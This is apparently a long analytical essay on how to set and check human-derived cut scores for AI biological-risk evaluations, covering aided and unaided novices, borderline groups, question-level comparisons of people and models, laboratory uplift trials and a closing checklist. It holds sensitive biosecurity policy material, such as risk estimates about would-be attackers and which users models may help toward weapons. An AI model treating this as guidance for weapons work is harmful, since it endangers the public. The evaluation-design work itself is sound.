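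Aided novices averaged 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test, above every cut in the table and Anthropic's mark of 0.221, but below OpenAI's mark of 0.31. Whether they count as reaching the expert level therefore depends on which mark the organiser uses. Their average comes from about 60 answers and has a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.39, which is enough to place it above the contrasting-groups cut but not to place it confidently above or below either company's mark.

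An average above the cut doesn't mean that every aided novice is above it. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, about 94% of them would score at least 0.119, compared with 4.5% of unaided novices under the earlier assumptions. A developer could report both percentages. They are more useful than the average to a regulator worried about misuse, who wants to know how many people a model raises above the cut.

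### When the choice of examinee changes the verdict

On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices using AI models scored 0.253, experts 0.325 and the models alone 0.492. If the cut score is the expert average, the models pass but the novices using them fail.

The reversal depends partly on the mark. Zhang and colleagues show the unaided novices' average on this test only in a chart, so the contrasting-groups cut can't be calculated from their printed numbers. But the midpoint would be below 0.253 if unaided novices averaged less than 0.181. They averaged 0.051 and 0.104 on the two similar tests, so aided novices would probably pass that cut along with the models.

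The gap between aided novices and experts may also be due to chance. Two participants answered each of the 40 questions, and about half of the 80 answers were aided. With about 40 aided answers, the standard error of the aided novices' average is about 0.07, as large as the gap.

An organiser who gets conflicting verdicts should start with the examinee the threshold describes. If that is the aided novice, a failing score is good evidence about people who use the model as these participants did, but weaker evidence about people who use it better. The models scored 0.492 on their own, so a novice who copied their answers would have done much better than 0.253. Attackers have time to learn this, and later models may take less skill to use.

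For a dangerous ability, testing both examinees and acting on the higher score therefore makes sense. This adds to any caution already built into the cut score, because the higher of two uncertain scores tends to be an overestimate.

### Building a borderline group from people

All the cut scores so far depend on an assumption about how people between novice and expert level would score, since neither Zhang and colleagues nor SecureBio tested anyone in that range. Testing a borderline group would provide that data. The most likely candidates are graduate students, laboratory technicians and scientists from neighbouring fields.

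The organiser would first describe the borderline person. For a threshold about known biological threats, this might be someone who can barely complete a standard virology procedure from a written protocol and can sometimes work out why it failed. Laboratory heads already watch their students and technicians work, so they would then name the ones who fit this description, without seeing their test scores.

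A job title isn't enough to choose people for the borderline group. A technician may grow cells every day without having to explain why a step works, while a doctoral student may know the theory but keep contaminating the cultures. The student would probably do better on a written test, even if the technician were more capable in the laboratory. A wide spread of scores in the borderline group would be a sign of this problem.

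The group must take the test without AI. Groups that differ clearly in skill can become almost indistinguishable once everyone has a model, and the organiser would then have no borderline between them at which to set the cut score. In an exercise that Anthropic describes, five teams planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI models. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

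The number of people needed depends on how precise the cut must be and how many questions each person answers. The table assumes that borderline people average 0.14 on the Virology Capabilities Test and that their true ability has a standard deviation of 0.06. Each person gets a different random selection of questions, and the cut is the group's mean score.

| 95% margin for the cut | 10 questions each | 30 questions each | 60 questions each |
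|---|---|---|---|
| ± 0.05 | 25 people | 12 people | 9 people |
| ± 0.03 | 67 people | 33 people | 24 people |
| ± 0.02 | 151 people | 74 people | 54 people |

The median works badly on a short test, although it is the usual recommendation. With ten questions, every score is a multiple of 0.1, so the median would probably be 0.1 or 0.2 even if the true borderline were 0.14. The median becomes usable with more questions, but it needs about 57% more people than the mean for the same margin. If each person answered 30 questions, a margin of 0.03 would require 52 people with the median and 33 with the mean.

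Giving each person questions from their own field would save time, but it would bring back the problem with the expert average. People in the borderline group should answer the same mix of questions as the model.

Thirty-three people answering 30 questions each would need roughly 250 to 500 hours in total at the experts' pace of 15 to 30 minutes a question. At the $50 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their participants with technical backgrounds, wages would come to about $12,000 to $25,000. Finding laboratory heads willing to classify their own staff could well be harder than finding the money. A dozen people would be enough if the cut is only for models that score around 0.5, because a margin of 0.05 is precise enough for that purpose.

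## Whether a cut score from humans holds for a model

A cut score that precisely separates human novices from experts can still misclassify an AI model. The organiser has to assume that a model with an expert's score resembles an expert in whatever makes the ability dangerous. That assumption can fail in several ways, most of which experiments could test.

### Whether equal scores mean equal ability

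People learn facts and bench skills together. A virologist who can explain why a cell culture died, for example, has usually lost some cultures of their own. A person's high score on a written virology test therefore suggests practical skill that the test doesn't measure. A model learns mostly from text and images, and may answer the same questions correctly without that practical skill.

Measurement invariance is the property that equal scores mean equal ability in two different kinds of examinee. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, define it question by question, starting from this equation:

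result on question i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + random error

Here αᵢ reflects how easy the question is, and λᵢ reflects how strongly the result depends on ability. Invariance holds if people and models of equal ability have the same chance of each possible result on every question. A weaker version requires only that λᵢ be the same for both. Suppose a question includes a photograph of dying cells that is easy to interpret for anyone who has grown cells, but hard for models that know just as much virology. The question then has a lower αᵢ for models and understates their ability.

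Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody should read a model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait without first checking that it is one. The standard check estimates α and λ separately for people and models, then tests whether the estimates differ. It needs large samples; according to *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), comparing two groups question by question takes hundreds or even thousands of examinees in each group. Thousands of models are publicly available, but many are adaptations of the same few, so they count as far fewer independent examinees.

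The question-by-question comparison goes by the name of differential item functioning. For each question, the analyst counts how many of the other questions each examinee got right, then compares people and models with the same count. If 80% of the people with 15 other correct answers get the question right, but only 50% of the models with 15 do, the question is unusually hard for models. Logistic regression does this for all the counts at once:

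ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, R is the number of other questions answered correctly, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the question works the same way for people and models. A nonzero β₃ means the gap between them changes with ability.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to six chatbots and two tests, a 22-question chemistry test that 931 school students had taken and the 40-question mathematical part of a university entrance exam. On the chemistry test, the students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%, but they got different questions right. A question about conservation of matter was answered correctly in 98% of the chatbots' attempts and by 48% of the students. For a question that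 involved diagrams of particles in solution, the figures were 48% and 92%. The regression flagged ten questions on each test. Two chemistry experts concluded that the chatbots did well where a formal rule gave the answer, and badly where they had to read a diagram, notice what the wording implied or carry out a long calculation.

To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times. The regression then flagged nothing on the entrance exam and only a few chemistry questions, mainly three that were poor measures of chemistry ability. But the students in this check were all different people, whereas the chatbot data came from running each of six chatbots about 20 times. So the results are good evidence about those six chatbots but weak evidence about chatbots in general.

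A second, simpler method flagged the same 20 questions and some others, but on all 20 it showed an advantage for the opposite group from the regression. On one question, which chatbots got right in 92% of attempts and 43% of students got right, the simpler method showed a disadvantage for chatbots. Somebody probably swapped the group labels. Anyone who repeats the analysis should check the direction of its results against the raw scores.

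Other comparisons also find that models and people struggle with different questions:

- Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 models with school pupils and language learners. On the best-matching set of reading questions, the correlation between the models' confidence in the right answer and the share of people who got it right ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds it was negative. These were fairly small open models.
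- In *RIDE* (2025), the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions for 35 models had a correlation of only 0.34 with the difficulty level that people had assigned to them.
- *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that eight models averaged 13.1 out of 30 on essays from the Thai bar exam and 42 students averaged 12.0. The hardest question for the models turned on a distinction between partners' duties to each other and to outsiders, and models that cited only one side of it lost most of their credit there.

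The abilities behind the scores may also divide differently in models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an attempt by Ilić and Gignac to fit a standard theory of human abilities to models' scores. They expected separate factors for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge, but found one general factor and another that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

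The best reply is that a regulator doesn't need the model to think like a virologist, because a correct explanation of why a culture died is useful whether it comes from a person or a model. Sühr and colleagues mainly object to attributing traits such as intelligence or personality to models, and they accept that comparing performance can be informative. This reply works for the questions on the test, but the cut is supposed to classify models by how much they could help with a whole project, most of which isn't on the test.

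Other parts of laboratory work may be much harder for models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra, whose score on the virology test is two and a half times the expert average, met only 40.8% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria came from what each laboratory had decided, so an agent with a different but equally good plan would have lost marks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) presents 100 new tasks because routine laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, while existing tests often use figures that scientists selected for publication.

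To test whether the human cut holds for a model, an organiser could compare a model with virologists who have about the same score, close to the cut. Both would advise on new laboratory problems that aren't on the test, and technicians would try the advice without knowing who gave it. If the virologists' advice worked 60% of the time and the model's 40%, testing each on about 95 problems would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A result like that would mean the human cut is too low for models and would flag some harmless ones. If the model's advice worked more often than the virologists', the cut would be too high, which is the more dangerous mistake.

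An easier check needs only one model. The organiser sorts the questions into types beforehand, such as recall, troubleshooting and image interpretation, then compares the model's score on each type with the scores of people who have the same total. Comparing single questions would be too noisy on the Virology Capabilities Test, because if each of the 36 virologists answered 30 of the 322 questions, there would be only about three expert answers per question.

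### Expertise and danger

Almost no virologists want to hurt anyone, and many couldn't make a weapon if they tried. A model that scores above a cut between novices and virologists therefore isn't necessarily dangerous.

The usual reply is to treat the cut as a floor, a score below which a model is unlikely to give serious help. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider a poor score on biology tests generally to be good evidence that a model adds little risk, and a good score to be highly ambiguous. According to METR, companies could until recently use such tests to help rule out risks, because models did worse than experts.

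A floor has to be lower than an ordinary contrasting-groups cut. With the assumed spreads from the worked example, 15% of virologists would fall below the cut of 0.119, so a model could score as high as some working virologists and still be judged harmless. About 95% of virologists would reach a floor of 0.058, but so would over 40% of the unaided novices, who averaged 0.051. On this test, a cautious floor would therefore allow only models that score about as low as a typical novice to be judged harmless.

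The floor also depends on the claim that any model able to give serious help would do well on the test. Models with uneven abilities could make that claim false. For example, a model that knows little virology might do poorly on the test but still give serious help because it is very good at writing code for laboratory robots.

There is some evidence against such extreme profiles in general-purpose language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one general factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten common tests. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) finds similarly shaped profiles across AI systems, with factual memory among the strongest abilities and action planning among the weakest. If that shape is typical, a model with strong action planning but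 weak factual memory should be rare.

Models that score low on one test and high on another may be rare but still too common to ignore. If one factor explains 75% of the variation in test scores, two typical tests have a correlation of about 0.75. Assuming normally distributed scores, a model one standard deviation below average on the first test would still have a 13% chance of being above average on the second. The correlation was also measured across both weak and strong models, and would probably be lower among models of similar overall ability. A regulator who relies on a single virology test could therefore clear a model that is dangerously capable in an area the test doesn't cover.

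The argument fails completely for specialised biology tools. A model that designs proteins may be unable to answer questions in English, in which case it would score zero on a virology test regardless of what it could design. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools. Of the 57 leading tools examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The review also describes language models that plan experiments and operate such tools, and the combination can be more capable than the language model alone. A floor should therefore apply to the whole system a user could assemble, with a separate test for design tools.

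One helpful model below the floor would show that the floor doesn't hold. The organiser could pick the models below it that seem most likely to be exceptions, such as strong programmers with weak biology, and measure whether they help people with other parts of the dangerous task. Finding no exception would be less conclusive, because even if ten randomly chosen models below the floor all proved unhelpful, up to about a quarter of such models could still be helpful.

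### From written answers to the laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 show how much written and practical results can differ. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on written and computer-based tasks. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

The main difference between the two studies is that a participant can copy a model's answer onto a form but can't copy a living cell culture. The studies also recruited different kinds of novices. Both used the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so older models can't explain the different results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses the term "real uplift risk" for help with actual laboratory work, as distinct from help with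 knowledge.

The trial was so small that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It was much less likely to miss a benefit as large as the one on the written tasks. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, as it did the odds of a correct written answer, about 17 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did.

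The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a culture or an unfamiliar machine is an obvious thing to ask about. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice might not have helped much. In its account of the trial, METR gives slow learning as one reason such experiments could underestimate what a model makes possible.

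A stronger reply is that models have improved since mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Hong and colleagues also saw the models frequently produce incorrect sequences in molecular cloning. Some of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill may therefore have been bad instruction, which newer models would partly correct. The cell culture results also suggest that hands-on skill was less of an obstacle than it looked. More than half of the novices without AI passed, although the planners had expected sterile technique and judging cells by eye to be hard to learn without a teacher.

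Only another trial can show whether better advice leads to more successes. To inform a cut score, the trial should compare several models, because the regulator needs to know whether people get better laboratory results with models that have higher written scores. One group of novices would have only the internet, another a model below the cut, and a third a model well above it. If the better model raised completion from 6.6% to 21.6% and the weaker one had no effect, about 80 people per group, or 240 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The first trial had 153 people. METR says that most of the cost is fixed and that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are there. It suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release.

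Until somebody runs that trial, a score above the cut on a written test justifies investigating a model's practical effect but doesn't measure it. The gap between written score and practical effect should matter less when the dangerous task is itself done on a computer, such as designing a genetic sequence.

### Unequal conditions

People and models rarely take a test under the same conditions. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, estimates that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources on the RNA design test. People could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. MCNAIR prices the tokens at $50 and a qualified person's time at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. Two to three hours would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The published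 range is lower, presumably because it allows for other costs or for people who finished early.

Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile on both parts of this test despite the smaller token budget, so more tokens wouldn't change that result. More tokens could change how it compares with the best person's score, the harder of Anthropic's two cut scores.

The model should have whatever resources a serious attacker could afford, since an attacker who needs an answer won't stop at $50. People should have enough time and the usual tools to show what they can do. Spending on the two therefore doesn't necessarily need to be equal. When a test departs from these conditions, the direction of each departure matters more than whether the model and the people worked under exactly the same conditions.

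| Departure | Effect | Error it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have too little time | Lowers the cut | False positive |
| Novices have little reason to try | Lowers the cut | False positive |
| Experts answer only questions in their own field | Raises the cut | False negative |
| The model has too few tokens or tools | Lowers the model's score | False negative |
| The model saw the questions in training | Raises the model's score | False positive |

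Several of these can occur in one study. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the experts had a shorter time limit and the novices had no bonus, both of which would lower the cut. Some participants also found questions from two of the public tests online, with answers, so the same questions could have been in the models' training data.

Regulators often can't tell which departures apply, because researchers don't report the conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that work with images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Biology reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and finds that they gave many details inconsistently and omitted a few altogether. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*,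 a report with a human baseline should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's.

This objection is the easiest to settle. The developer can run the model with budgets of $50, $100, $200 and so on until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound, and the developer shouldn't clear a model that scores just below the cut. Retesting ten experts with twice as much time, on questions they haven't seen, would show roughly how much the original time limit lowered the cut.

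### Novices or specialists as the users

Developers mostly test novices, but novices may not be the people a model helps most. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate training in science.

The argument for concentrating on novices is that they far outnumber specialists. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass deaths, in a country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs. About 300 people would have the motive, with only a one-in-five chance that any of them had a biology PhD. A specialist would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal risks.

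A model's safeguards, though, should depend on how much the model changes each group's chance of success. If it raised a novice's chance from one in a million to three in a million, the 300 novices would add 0.0006 expected attacks. If it raised a specialist's chance from 1% to 2%, the specialists would add 0.002, more than three times as much, despite being rare. Different starting chances could reverse the result, and nobody knows the real ones. Small groups that combine several people's skills complicate the calculation further.

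Specialists may also benefit sooner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology could gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Established specialists would mainly gain speed and breadth. Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why AI seems to help trained researchers more than it helped the novices in their study. There is little direct evidence. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy more than students', but neither gain was statistically significant.

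If the relevant user is a specialist, both reference groups change.

| User and task | Lower group | Higher group | Examinee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice making a known weapon | Unaided novices | People who can carry out the known procedures | Novice with the model |
| Specialist developing a new weapon | Unaided working specialists | Rare experts who can produce original designs | Specialist with the model |

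Working virologists thus move from the higher group to the lower one. Their average of 0.222 on the Virology Capabilities Test would no longer indicate danger. If the rare experts averaged 0.45, the midpoint between the two groups would be 0.336 instead of 0.137. An examinee scoring 0.25 would be above the cut for novices but below the one for specialists.

The best reply is that a developer can use both cut scores. Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons already describe different users, and so do OpenAI's. The higher cut, for specialists, is hard to set in practice because hardly anyone belongs to its reference group. METR also expects success to be harder to define in original research than in established procedures.

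Experts differ more from one another than novices do, which makes small groups of them hard to compare. A crossover design reduces this problem by having each specialist do one task with AI and a matched task without it. Half start with AI. If the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.7, 12 specialists would give about as precise an estimate of the model's effect as 80 split between two groups. The tasks must be equally hard, and what people learn on the first must not help them with the second.

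*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or another model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a known virus, and one expert marked the plans. Beam's developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help, although it acknowledged the small sample and a significant outlier. That conclusion is too strong because a trial this small could easily miss a real benefit to novices. The trial also provides no evidence about whether either model helps specialists.

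Repeating the crossover with novices, science graduates and specialists for each new generation of models would show which group benefits first. If specialists' scores rise a generation or two before novices' do, a cut score based on novices would give its warning too late.

### A checklist for judging a human-derived cut

The first failures in this list make a cut score meaningless, while the later ones shift it or make it less precise, often by an amount one can estimate.

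1. Do the groups match the user and task in the capability threshold? If the threshold concerns specialists and the lower group consists of novices, reject the cut.
2. Would a model or tool need the tested ability to give dangerous help? If it wouldn't, a score below the cut can't clear it. This rules out written tests for specialised design tools.
3. Did somebody assign people to the groups without using their scores on this test? If not, the cut repeats an earlier decision and needs new groups.
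4. Do models with higher scores produce better practical results? If nobody has checked, use the cut to decide which models need further testing, and don't treat a score above it as proof of danger.
5. Did the model have suitable tools, a version that doesn't refuse, and a budget at which its score had stopped rising? If not, disregard a score below the cut. A score above it still counts.
6. Near the cut, do people and models get the same kinds of questions right? If not, report each kind separately and look first at the kind closest to the dangerous task.
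7. Did the researchers report people's time limits, resources, pay and choice of questions? If not, ask for them. If a departure probably raised the cut, lower it by a plausible amount or retest some of the people.
8. Does the cut come with a confidence interval and both error rates? If the model's score lies inside the interval, the cut hasn't classified the model, and the regulator should require the safeguards while someone tests more people.
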